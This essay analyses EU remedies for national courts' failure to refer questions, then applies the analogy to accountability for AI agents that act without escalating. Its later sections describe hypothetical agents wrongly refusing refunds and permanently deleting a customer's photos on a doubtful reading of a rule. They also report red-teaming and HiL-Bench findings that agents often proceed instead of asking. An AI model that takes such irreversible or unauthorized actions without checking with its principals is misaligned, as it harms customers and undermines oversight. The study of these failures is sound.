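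He would need a right under EU law that the German courts had infringed. The equal treatment directive gives individuals rights, but his claim would fail if the protection for partners in law firms came only from the British statute. If the directive did protect him, he would have to show that the German courts manifestly misread it when they accepted the different treatment of older partners. He would need rulings from before October 2018 that clearly pointed to the opposite answer. If he had them, the refusal to refer would strengthen his case. Finally, he would have to show that the misreading cost him the two missing years of payments.

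Causation looks almost impossible to prove if the failure to refer is treated as the cause of the loss. A claimant would have to show what the Court of Justice would have answered, that the national court would have applied that answer in his favour, and that nothing else would have defeated his case. Austria argued in *Köbler* that nobody may base a claim on a guess about what the Court of Justice would have decided. The Court rejected Köbler's claim on other grounds and did not address the argument.

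The September 2026 judgments make the problem easier, at least as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarizes them. The loss must result from the breach of the rule that gives the claimant rights. The claimant can therefore ask what a correct judgment would have given him, without having to work out what would have happened if the court had referred the question. If the correct answer is uncertain, the court hearing the damages claim can now refer the question itself, as the courts in Vienna and Lisbon did.

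On this approach, Köbler would probably have had little trouble proving causation. He claimed the increment from January 1995 to 28 February 2001, the day he completed 15 years at Innsbruck. A correct judgment would have counted his earlier service abroad and presumably given him the increment for those 74 months, so his loss would have been easy to calculate.

The Air Atlantis employees' losses are harder to estimate. A correct judgment in 2009 would have recognized that part of the business had passed to TAP, but a court may still have to estimate how long each employee would have stayed at TAP, what TAP would have paid them, and what they earned elsewhere in the meantime. Some might have lost their jobs later for unrelated reasons.

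Some legal systems compensate people for losing a chance. If a court of last instance wrongly fails to refer a question on which €10,000 depends, and the claimant had a 30% chance of a favourable answer from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a court that valued the lost chance would award €3,000. A *Köbler* claim would instead yield the full €10,000 if the decision was manifestly wrong and caused the loss, and nothing otherwise. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2003 that states may apply more generous rules of their own, so national law could compensate for the lost chance, although EU law does not require it to.

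### How often claims succeed

Few people have sued, and very few have won. *Why is the Köbler Principle Not Applied in Practice?* found only about 35 reported actions across 28 member states in the 13 years after the Köbler judgment, or about one per state per decade. Four succeeded. Varga (2020) later put the number of awards at five in 15 years. Her book, *The Effectiveness of the Köbler Liability in National Courts*, draws on 300 national judgments from the 28 member states.

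These figures may miss settlements and unreported cases. They also do not show how many deserving claims fail, because nobody knows how often courts of last instance wrongly decide not to refer a question, or how often they then answer it wrongly and cause a loss. Awards are few partly because the Court of Justice deliberately limited liability to exceptional cases. But five awards in 15 years across the whole EU would be surprisingly few if the remedy worked for most manifest errors. According to Varnay's (2021) review of her work, Varga found little more than traces of this liability in national practice. She attributes some of the obstacles to the Court's own definition and others to national law and the habits of national judges.

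A Hungarian claim shows how national obstacles can accumulate. The European Court of Human Rights' *Repcevirág Szövetkezet v. Hungary* (2015) sets out the facts as the claimant presented them. An agricultural cooperative bought expensive machines, lent them to its members free of charge, and deducted the value-added tax (VAT) it had paid on them. The tax authority refused the deduction and fined the cooperative. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the authority's decision, relying on a 1981 European Court of Justice ruling about potato storage. The cooperative argued that the ruling addressed a different question under an older directive, and it sued the Supreme Court for damages.

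A court in Budapest rejected the claim because the cooperative had sued the Supreme Court under Hungarian law instead of suing the state under EU law. The appeal court disagreed with this reasoning but still dismissed the claim, because the cooperative had not relied on EU law in the original tax case. Hungary's highest court, by then called the Kúria, agreed in 2013 and refused to refer the question of whether EU law allows a claim to be dismissed on that ground. The cooperative then complained to the Constitutional Court, which held that it could not review a refusal to refer. None of these courts decided whether the Supreme Court had manifestly misread the VAT directive.

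The refusal to consider an argument that nobody had raised in the tax case is understandable, since the Supreme Court had no chance to respond to it. But the condition is hard to reconcile with the duty to refer, which can apply even when neither party mentions EU law. In practice, a litigant who may later want to claim damages should rely on EU law from the start, ask for a reference and use every available appeal.

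The court that a claimant is suing may also be the one that decides the claim. Balieva, in *The Court of the EU Ruled That a National Court*, summarizes *Vivacom Bulgaria*, a December 2024 judgment about a damages claim against Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent a supreme court from hearing, at last instance, a case in which it is the defendant, provided that the arrangements exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. Assigning the case to a different panel of judges can help, but those judges must still decide whether their colleagues made a manifest and inexcusable mistake, and they may be reluctant to find that they did.

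The reasons that *Remling* requires courts to give could help future claimants, because a cited ruling that plainly contradicts the court's conclusion is good evidence of a manifest breach. But reasons can also help the state. The Austrian judges explained how they had read *Schöning-Kougebetopoulou*, and Köbler lost because the Court of Justice treated their reading as an honest and excusable mistake.

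## Infringement proceedings by the European Commission

Under Article 258 TFEU, the European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for any breach of EU law, including a breach by its highest court. Unlike a claim for damages, this doesn't require somebody who had a right, lost money and is willing to sue. Another member state can also bring such an action, but hardly ever does.

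### From complaint to judgment

The European Commission's *Infringement procedure* describes a series of steps, each of which gives the state a chance to correct the problem. The last column below gives the dates for *Commission v France*, the case about the Conseil d'État and dividend tax, from the French text of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2018).

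| Step | What happens | *Commission v France* |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A citizen, a business or anyone else reports a suspected breach. The Commission can also start from its own investigations. | Several complaints followed the Conseil d'État's decisions of 10 December 2012. |
| Letter of formal notice | The Commission asks the state for a detailed reply, usually within two months. | 27 November 2014. France replied on 26 January 2015. |
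| Reasoned opinion | The Commission explains why it sees a breach and asks the state to comply, again usually within two months. | 29 April 2016. France replied on 28 June 2016. |
| Court action | The Commission asks the Court of Justice to declare a breach. | 10 July 2017 |
| Judgment | If the Court declares a breach, the state must comply. | 4 October 2018 |

According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), states and the Commission resolve two thirds of infringement cases after the first letter and about 95% before any court action. Cases closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average. That year, the Commission opened 552 procedures and took 71 cases to the Court (Bonini, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*, 2026).

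The Court's first judgment normally carries no fine, and the exception, for states that fail to notify the laws implementing a directive, does not apply to failures to refer. If the state does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 TFEU. Since the Treaty of Lisbon it can do so without sending another reasoned opinion, as *Old Dog Learns New Tricks* explains. According to its *Financial sanctions*, the Commission must then propose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both, based on the seriousness of the breach, its duration and the state's ability to pay. The Court decides the final amount.

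The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the basic daily penalty at €3,560 and gives each country a factor based on its GDP. France's factor is 4.38, so a daily penalty against it would be about €15,600 before any adjustment for seriousness and duration. The minimum lump sum the Commission proposes is €14,557,000 for France and €100,000 for Malta.

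These fines are rather poorly suited to a failure to refer. A state that has broken EU tax law can comply by repaying the tax, but it is unclear what a state could still do about a missing reference once its supreme court has closed the case. The threat of a fine probably serves mainly to make the state correct the court's wrong answer to the question of interpretation.

### Italy in 2003 and Spain in 2009

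The Court of Justice first dealt with infringements by national courts in cases about how those courts had interpreted EU law. In *Commission v Italy*, decided ten weeks after *Köbler*, Italian courts had consistently interpreted a statute in a way that conflicted with EU law. The Court found Italy in breach for not amending the statute, and so avoided blaming the judges directly. Turmo points out, however, that both the Commission and the Court cited the case-law of the Court of Cassation.

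In *Commission v Spain*, the breach came from a single judgment of the Spanish Supreme Court, which had not made a reference. Accounts differ on whether the Commission complained about the failure to refer. Turmo writes that the Commission denied doing so, while Daniel Sarmiento writes in *Judicial Infringements at the Court of Justice* (Wolters Kluwer) that it raised the point too late and the Court of Justice declared it inadmissible. On either account, the Court of Justice ruled only on the Supreme Court's misreading of EU law.

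### The tax on dividends

France wanted to avoid taxing the same profits twice, once when a subsidiary earned them and again when its parent company passed them on to shareholders. If a French parent receives €300 in dividends from a French subsidiary, the dividends carry a tax credit of half their value, €150. When the parent distributes the €300, it owes an advance tax of €150, and the credit cancels it. If the €300 comes from a foreign subsidiary instead, there is no credit, so the parent has to pay €100 in advance tax and can distribute only €200.

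In 2001 the French company Accor asked the tax authorities to repay the advance tax on its foreign dividends. They refused, and Accor sued, as did another company, Rhodia. Both companies won in two lower courts, neither of which made a reference. The Conseil d'État quashed the appeal judgments and in July 2009 made a reference to the Court of Justice. In *Accor* (2011), the Court held that the difference in treatment was unlawful. It also allowed France to demand evidence of the tax foreign subsidiaries had paid, as long as the evidence was not practically impossible or excessively difficult to provide.

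*Accor* did not settle what happens when profits pass through two foreign companies. Suppose an Italian manufacturer pays tax on its profits and sends a dividend to an Italian holding company, which pays no tax on it and passes it on to its French parent. Under the Conseil d'État's decisions of December 2012, only tax paid by the holding company counted, so the parent could recover nothing. If all three companies had been French, a credit at each stage would have prevented double taxation.

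France argued that its system took into account only the company paying the dividend, and that it did not have to adapt its rules to other countries' taxes. But it did not dispute that the credits protected a wholly French chain at every stage, and the Court held that France could not refuse equivalent treatment to a cross-border chain.

### Two complaints upheld and two rejected

The Commission made four complaints about the decisions of 2012:

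| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Conseil d'État ignored tax paid by a foreign subsidiary's own subsidiary. | Upheld. France breached the freedom of establishment and the free movement of capital. |
| It demanded too much evidence from companies. | Rejected. The Commission did not show that the demands made refunds excessively difficult to obtain. |
| It capped refunds at a third of the dividends received. | Rejected. The cap matched the advance tax that the parent had paid. |
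| It should have made a second reference. | Upheld. France breached Article 267. |

In the earlier example, the Commission challenged the cap by comparing the maximum refund of €100 with the €150 credit that a French dividend would have carried. The Court replied that the parent had paid only €100, so a refund of €100 put it in an equivalent position.

The Court upheld the complaint about the failure to refer only for the question that the Conseil d'État had answered wrongly. It did not decide whether the Conseil d'État should also have referred the questions about evidence and the cap. The Conseil d'État had answered those acceptably, and one breach was enough for the Commission to win.

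This was the first infringement action in which the Court found that a failure to refer breached EU law. It had already criticized such failures in *Köbler* and in the Air Atlantis case, but there it was answering questions from judges hearing damages claims. The Court needed little argument to hold France responsible for the Conseil d'État, because a state answers for its courts under Article 258 just as it does under *Köbler*.

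Advocate General Melchior Wathelet thought that the earlier reference strengthened the duty to refer, because the judges needed to know what the answer in *Accor* required of them. Turmo suggests that the reference could equally count in the judges' favour, since it showed they were willing to ask. The Court did not mention the point, so it remains unclear how much a national court may work out for itself after the Court has answered its questions.

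### Later disagreement as proof of earlier doubt

The Court relied partly on its own disagreement with the Conseil d'État in 2018 to show that the answer had not been obvious in 2012. There is a strong objection that this reasoning is circular. If a wrong answer proves that there was reasonable doubt, a court of last instance breaches its duty to refer whenever it answers a question wrongly without referring it, and finding that breach adds nothing to finding that the answer was wrong. The *acte clair* exception would then protect only judges who turn out to be right, which they cannot know when they decide.

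The Commission went further and argued that its different reading of *Accor* was enough to show that the Conseil d'État's solution was open to doubt. On that view, the Commission could establish a breach of Article 267 in almost any case by disagreeing with the judgment afterwards.

The best reply to the objection about hindsight is that when the French judges distinguished *Test Claimants* in 2012, they already could not be certain that the Court of Justice would find the distinction equally obvious. Turmo adds that the court setting a precedent should decide how far it extends, and that French scholars had raised the problem of subsidiaries' subsidiaries as early as 2009.

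Even without hindsight, the standard is demanding, because a judge can seldom be certain how another court will see a distinction. Jean-Denis Combrexelle, who presided over the Conseil d'État's litigation section, objected that supreme courts should not be confined to "interpreting the obvious", in Turmo's translation. His objection is really to the 1982 *CILFIT* rule, which permits them to do roughly that and no more when the Court of Justice has not already answered the question.

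A British case gave the Court a chance to do better. Swedish investors had won an arbitration award of about €178 million against Romania for ending an investment aid scheme early. The Commission regarded payment as unlawful state aid and prohibited it. On 19 February 2020, while EU law still applied during the Brexit transition, the UK Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the investors to enforce the award. It relied on a Treaty provision that protects certain obligations under international agreements that a state made before joining the EU.

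In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the Supreme Court should have referred the meaning of that provision. Its reasons rested on facts from before the British judgment:

- The Court of Justice had never ruled on how the provision applied to the arbitration convention.
- The Commission had already adopted the opposite reading, and litigation over its decision was pending in the EU courts.
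- Two lower English courts had declined to decide the point because of that litigation.
- A Swedish court had refused to enforce the same award in January 2019.

The Commission's disagreement was much better evidence of doubt here than in the French case, because the British judges knew about it before they ruled. The Court also mentioned that the judges had got the answer wrong, but its finding of doubt did not depend on this. However, nobody challenged the Court's reasoning. The UK submitted no observations, and the Court gave judgment by default, according to *The United Kingdom has infringed EU law* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024).

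### What the Commission can do that a claimant cannot

In infringement proceedings, the Commission does not need to prove that a court's error was manifest. In *Commission v France*, it had to show only that there was reasonable doubt about the interpretation, so legal uncertainty helped its case. Köbler's claim for damages, by contrast, failed because legal uncertainty made the Austrian judges' mistake excusable.

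An infringement action does not need a victim either. The Romanian farmer could not claim damages because, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained, the rule on measuring farmland protected only the EU's finances. That would not prevent an infringement action over a refusal to refer. *Systemic criterion in the use of infringement proceedings* (Prete, 2023) notes that the Court can declare a breach "regardless of the frequency or the scale" of the conduct. In principle, the Commission could even bring an action when a national court should have referred a question but answered it correctly itself. In both cases that the Commission has won, the national court had also given a wrong answer.

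The Commission can also challenge a pattern of not referring questions, as it did in Sweden. The Swedish Supreme Court made only two references between 1995 and 2004, according to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2009). In October 2004 the Commission sent Sweden a reasoned opinion linking the low number to the system of permission to appeal. The government had two months to explain how it would encourage references, according to JURIST's *Swedish courts not referring enough cases to European court, Commission says* (2004).

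No single litigant could have brought that complaint. But a low number of references is weak evidence by itself, since a court that hears few doubtful questions of EU law will also refer few. The dispute never reached the Court of Justice. Sweden changed its law to require courts of last instance to give reasons for not referring a question, although SIEPS (2010) doubted that the proceedings or the new law had much effect on the courts' caution about referring.

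### Why a complaint may lead nowhere

The European Court of Auditors (2024) describes the Commission's power to open infringement proceedings as discretionary. Of the 552 procedures the Commission opened in 2025, 370 concerned states that were late in putting directives into national law. The remaining 182 covered every other kind of breach, an average of fewer than seven per member state.

Judicial errors are also harder to settle than most breaches, because the government has to answer to the Commission for courts it cannot instruct. If a ministry has misapplied EU law, the government can usually tell it to stop. The French government could defend the Conseil d'État before the Court of Justice, but it could not order the judges to make a reference, then or in a later case. It could at most propose legislation, as the Swedish government did, or use its own powers to repair the consequences.

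The national judgment also stands after an infringement ruling. The European Commission (2022) tells complainants that the Court of Justice cannot quash the decision as an appeal court could, or order the state to pay damages to the person harmed. The state must decide how to comply, which may include resolving the original dispute. Heinz-Günter Gondert could have complained to the Commission about the German court's silence, but he could not have forced it to act, and a judgment against Germany would not by itself have secured his pension.

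### Two findings by the end of 2026

The Court of Justice upheld complaints against France in 2018 and the United Kingdom in 2024 about a failure to refer. There appears to have been no third case by December 2026. *Commission v Poland*, decided on 18 December 2025, also concerned a national court, but the Court lists it as a case about the primacy of EU law and judicial independence. It held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was no longer an independent and impartial tribunal established by law (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026, *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*).

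After the French judgment, Sarmiento described infringement actions as a "pseudo-direct appeal" against national courts and expected them to subject supreme court decisions to regular review. In the eight years since, the Court of Justice has made only one further finding of this kind, and it concerns the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. Turmo's expectation that the procedure would serve mainly as a deterrent has proved more accurate. But its deterrent effect is doubtful, because the Commission is very unlikely to act when a court wrongly decides not to refer a question.

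## Who answers when an AI agent decides without asking

A government cannot order its highest court to refer a question, but a retailer can overrule a refusal by its AI returns agent, rewrite the agent's instructions the same afternoon or switch the agent off. The retailer therefore has fewer excuses when the agent fails to escalate a question than a state has when its court wrongly decides not to refer one.

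### What carries over from courts

A returns policy, like EU law, has an authorized interpreter, and the agent does not have that role. The agent may also tend to find the answer clear. Asking takes it much less time than it takes a court, but its developer may have trained it to finish tasks, and the retailer may judge it by how many requests it closes without human help. The people affected, like appellants who receive the Dutch Council of State's standard text, see only the result.

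The law on human agents deals with a similar situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others. Under the Restatement, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal, the person the agent acts for, wants done, and sometimes must also ask for clarification. Kolt uses these rules to work out what people should demand of AI agents, but does not argue that the rules already bind software. He suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

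### What does not carry over

The independence of judges and the finality of their judgments were arguments for limiting damages claims to manifest errors. A company cannot make either argument for its agent, so any leniency towards the agent needs a different justification, which is a matter for the fault standard.

In the EU, the Court of Justice settles what the law means, and a member state pays if its supreme court gets the law badly wrong. The retailer has both roles. Its head of returns decides what "unused" means, and the retailer pays if the refusal was wrong. Once a customer sues, she therefore has a reason to prefer the strict reading. Her reading binds the agent but not the customer, and a court hearing the claim would interpret the policy itself. EU consumer law generally resolves doubt about a written contract term in the consumer's favour.

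A model owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages, and the threat of having to pay gives it no reason to act differently. Judges do not pay damages under *Köbler* either, but they have reputations to protect. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt also thinks that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, in which case a penalty would be the wrong remedy even if it could motivate the agent.

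Finally, a company can rerun an agent's decision, whereas nobody can test how the Portuguese Supreme Court would have ruled in 2009 with an answer from the Court of Justice. The retailer can give its agent the jacket conversation another 100 times, then do the same with an added instruction to ask whenever the policy leaves a term undefined. If the agent escalates five times under the old instructions and 80 times under the new ones, the retailer has good evidence that the added instruction would have prevented most such failures. The retailer needs the same version of the model and the same documents to run this test. A single rerun would prove little, because a model can reach different outcomes on the same request, as DRIP-R showed.

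### Compensation, deterrence and information

Kolt gives two aims for liability: to compensate people whom an agent harms, and to make those who build and use agents more careful. The court model suggests a third aim, finding out where decisions go wrong.

Compensation matters as much when an agent makes a mistake as when a court does. The organization that deploys the agent should pay it, because the agent can't and the customer can't see who else contributed to the mistake.

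Deterrence works only on people and companies that can change the agent. It will also be weak where each loss is small. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of €80 and 20 customers successfully challenge the refusal, the retailer pays €1,600 instead of €80,000 and has little financial reason to look for the other 980 customers.

Information about missed referrals is more useful with an AI agent than with a court. A retailer that discovers its agent failed to escalate a question can correct every later conversation, while a ruling against a supreme court may not influence its next decision. The retailer must also have the duty to gather this information, because it holds the messages, the policy and the agent's instructions.

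### Claims by customers

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot involved a small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the same website with a policy that did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back, applied for a partial refund and did not get one.

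According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

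Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, and it offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight.

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada's rule was clear and the chatbot got it wrong, as an agent does when it refunds a muddy jacket, so the case was not about a missed escalation. The tribunal's reasoning also helps a customer more when the agent is too generous. Suppose the agent tells her before she buys the jacket that she may try it on at home, and the retailer later refuses a refund. Like Moffatt, she relied on what she was told and lost money. If the agent instead wrongly refuses a refund after she has bought the jacket, she has not relied on anything it told her. She has to claim under the returns policy, and she wins if the court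 prefers her reading.

That second claim does not depend on whether the agent should have asked somebody, just as a failure to refer cannot by itself make a state liable.

In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. But a more senior court has since reached a similar result. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company. Its chatbot had wrongly told a website visitor that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery.

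The claimant, a consumer association called Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace why it had given these answers, and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own accurate texts. The judges still treated the answers as the company's own conduct, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its answers. The company had shown it could do so after the complaint, when it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The same reasoning would apply to a retailer that can fix a missed escalation by adding a line to its agent's instructions.

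DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as a possible trend towards strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for what chatbots tell visitors to a company's own website. That may go too far, since the Canadian tribunal applied a test of reasonable care and the German judges allowed an appeal. The law firm found no similar US decision. However, a 2025 California statute bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

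The German case also suggests a remedy for small losses. Verbraucherzentrale NRW won an order to stop the false statements, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each further breach, without having to find a patient who had lost money. The European Commission likewise does not need a victim to bring an infringement action. An association could seek a similar order against a retailer for 1,000 wrong refusals, if the refusals broke consumer law and the association found out about them.

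### Lost photographs and the Product Liability Directive

Some missed escalations cause more harm than a lost refund. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly counts software as a product, and it applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026.

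The Directive would not help the customer with the jacket, because a refused refund is a purely financial loss. The Directive covers only losses that result from death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for work and data that they use professionally.

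But suppose an online photo service tells its AI agent to delete accounts that have been "inactive" for two years. A customer logs in every month to look at her family pictures but has not uploaded any for three years. The agent takes "inactive" to mean "without uploads", does not ask the policy owner, and permanently deletes the pictures. The Directive covers this loss of personal data.

The customer would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Failing to ask is not enough to show this, because an agent that guesses correctly in her case deletes nothing, and one that misreads a refund rule endangers nobody. However, people can reasonably expect software not to destroy their photographs on a doubtful reading of a rule. A court could find that the agent was unsafe because it could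 take an irreversible step without checking with a human. The photo service might blame the vague rule, but this defence looks weak if the service built that rule into the agent, because the court must consider the product's design. The existence of a newer agent that asks more often would not by itself make this one defective.

Several rules on evidence would help her. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the photo service to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. If the service does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her allegation is likely. The service can rebut any of these presumptions. Litigants before supreme courts have no such help.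 A court that fails to give the reasons *Remling* requires has breached EU law, but the breach creates no presumption that its answer was wrong.

The photo service counts as a manufacturer if it developed the agent, even solely for its own use. The company that supplied the underlying model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the customer can recover her whole loss from either, and neither can exclude its liability to her by contract. The model's supplier is not liable if it proves that the problem lay in the way the photo service designed the agent. If the service bought a finished agent, the seller may be the manufacturer instead, though the service can become the manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the agent before using it.

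### Four candidates

Outside these cases of injury and lost property or data, the law gives less guidance on how to divide responsibility. Kolt calls the difficulty of dividing it the "many hands" problem. If liability depended on how closely a company controlled its agent, companies could escape liability by controlling their agents less. He suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

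By that test, the **deploying organization** comes first. It decides what work the agent does and whether anybody is available to answer its questions, and it can usually afford to pay. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI agents to human staff, whose mistakes already bind their employer. The Restatement of Agency also makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. By analogy, a retailer could be at fault for installing an agent without testing whether it refers questions to a person.

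The **policy owner**, here the head of returns, could have prevented the dispute over the jacket most easily, by adding a sentence about trying clothes on, but that alone does not mean she should be held accountable for leaving it out. Every rule has gaps, and an organization may leave one deliberately so that somebody can judge unusual cases when they arise. If she were held accountable for each ambiguity, she would write much longer rules and still miss some. A short rule is workable because others can ask her about unclear cases.

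The **team that configured the agent** writes its instructions and decides which documents and tools it can use and whether it has a way to escalate. If they are employees, the retailer normally answers to customers for their work. If they are outside contractors, little changes for the customer, as Aesthetify learned, but the retailer may be able to recover its losses under the contract.

The **developer of the model** influences whether the agent notices doubt about what an instruction means. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, appeared unable to recognize reliably when they should defer to their owners. The developer can train the model to do this better for every customer at once, but cannot know what one retailer means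 by "unused" or whether that retailer has anybody available to ask.

Developers and vendors do face some claims from outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. It also cites California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked a publishing group to scams (LG München I, 2026). Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. Google runs that search service itself, so the ruling does not settle how a court would divide responsibility between a retailer and the company whose model it rents.

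Blycha and colleagues argue that existing systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for its actions. They treat strict liability for deployers as an open question, and warn that it could discourage companies from using agents unless there are better ways to manage and insure the risk. The problem is real where agents from several companies act together, but much smaller on a returns desk, where the customer knows which shop sold her the jacket.

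### Accountability inside the company

Inside the company, a missed escalation matters even if the agent guessed right. The company should not stop at the conclusion that "the AI" made a mistake. Its reruns and files can show which person or team has something to fix:

| What the retailer finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The agent had no way to reach the head of returns. | The team that configured the agent |
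| Its instructions told it to settle every request itself. | Whoever approved those instructions |
| Managers expected it to close 95% of requests without human help. | The managers who set the target |
| It had escalated the meaning of "unused" several times and got no reply. | The head of returns |
| It had clear instructions and a working way to ask, but still guessed. | The configuring team, for its testing, and the developer, if the model keeps failing in reruns |
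| Nobody had ever noticed the ambiguity. | Nobody for the gap in the rule, but the head of returns must now settle it |

Several rows may apply to the same refusal to refer. For example, the configuring team may have told the agent to settle everything because of a 95% target. Retraining that team would then achieve little while the target remained.

The retailer should also avoid charging the cost of each wrong refund to the department it blames. Otherwise, the head of returns would have a reason to deny that her rule was ambiguous, the configuring team would have a reason to say that it was, and both would have less reason to report a lucky guess. Paying customers from a central budget lets the company compensate them promptly and lets staff admit what went wrong without adding to their department's costs.

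## How often AI agents proceed when they should ask

A retailer can rerun its own agent's conversations to see how often the agent escalates questions about the meaning of "unused". Several groups of researchers have measured this kind of escalation across many models. A test that counts missed escalations, unlike DRIP-R, needs someone to decide beforehand when an agent should ask. Most researchers decide this by taking a complete set of instructions and removing or spoiling part of it.

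### HiL-Bench and its planted gaps

In April 2026 Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, adapted 300 tasks from two existing tests. Half require the agent to change a piece of software, and half require it to answer a question by querying a database. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, usually three to five in each:

- **Missing information (42%).** The agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.
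- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** The agent must select "countries in the Middle East", a list that differs from one user to another.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** The request concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent has a tool for asking a human questions, with a language model playing the human. If a question targets a planted gap, the tool returns the missing answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve itself. These conditions favour asking, and an agent whose managers expect it to close 95% of requests without help would probably ask less.

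Most of the gaps become apparent only after the work has begun. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task descriptions but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, "unused" may seem clear to a returns agent until a customer mentions that she has tried the jacket on.

The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, but that at least one model usually completed when given all the information. An agent that fails one of these tasks has therefore probably failed to ask, or asked badly.

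### Recall, precision and Ask-F1

Recall is the share of planted gaps that the agent asks about, and the rest is its rate of missed escalations. Precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which each target a different gap. Its recall is 75% (3/4) and its precision is 60% (3/5).

Ask-F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

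Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 67%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of those figures would be 44%, but its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

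### The results of April 2026

In the results below, a model completed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to decide when to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
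| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 39%. On the software tasks, every model missed more than 60%. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the models already know about programming. An agent that has seen thousands of similar programs fills a gap with the usual solution, whereas a database's own odd definitions make the gap easier to notice. The word "unused" may be risky for the same reason, because its meaning seems obvious.

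The completion rates look worse than the recall figures partly because the agent has to find every gap in a task to complete it. If it finds each gap 61% of the time, it finds all four in a typical database task about 14% of the time. With three attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is about 36%, close to what Opus 4.6 achieved.

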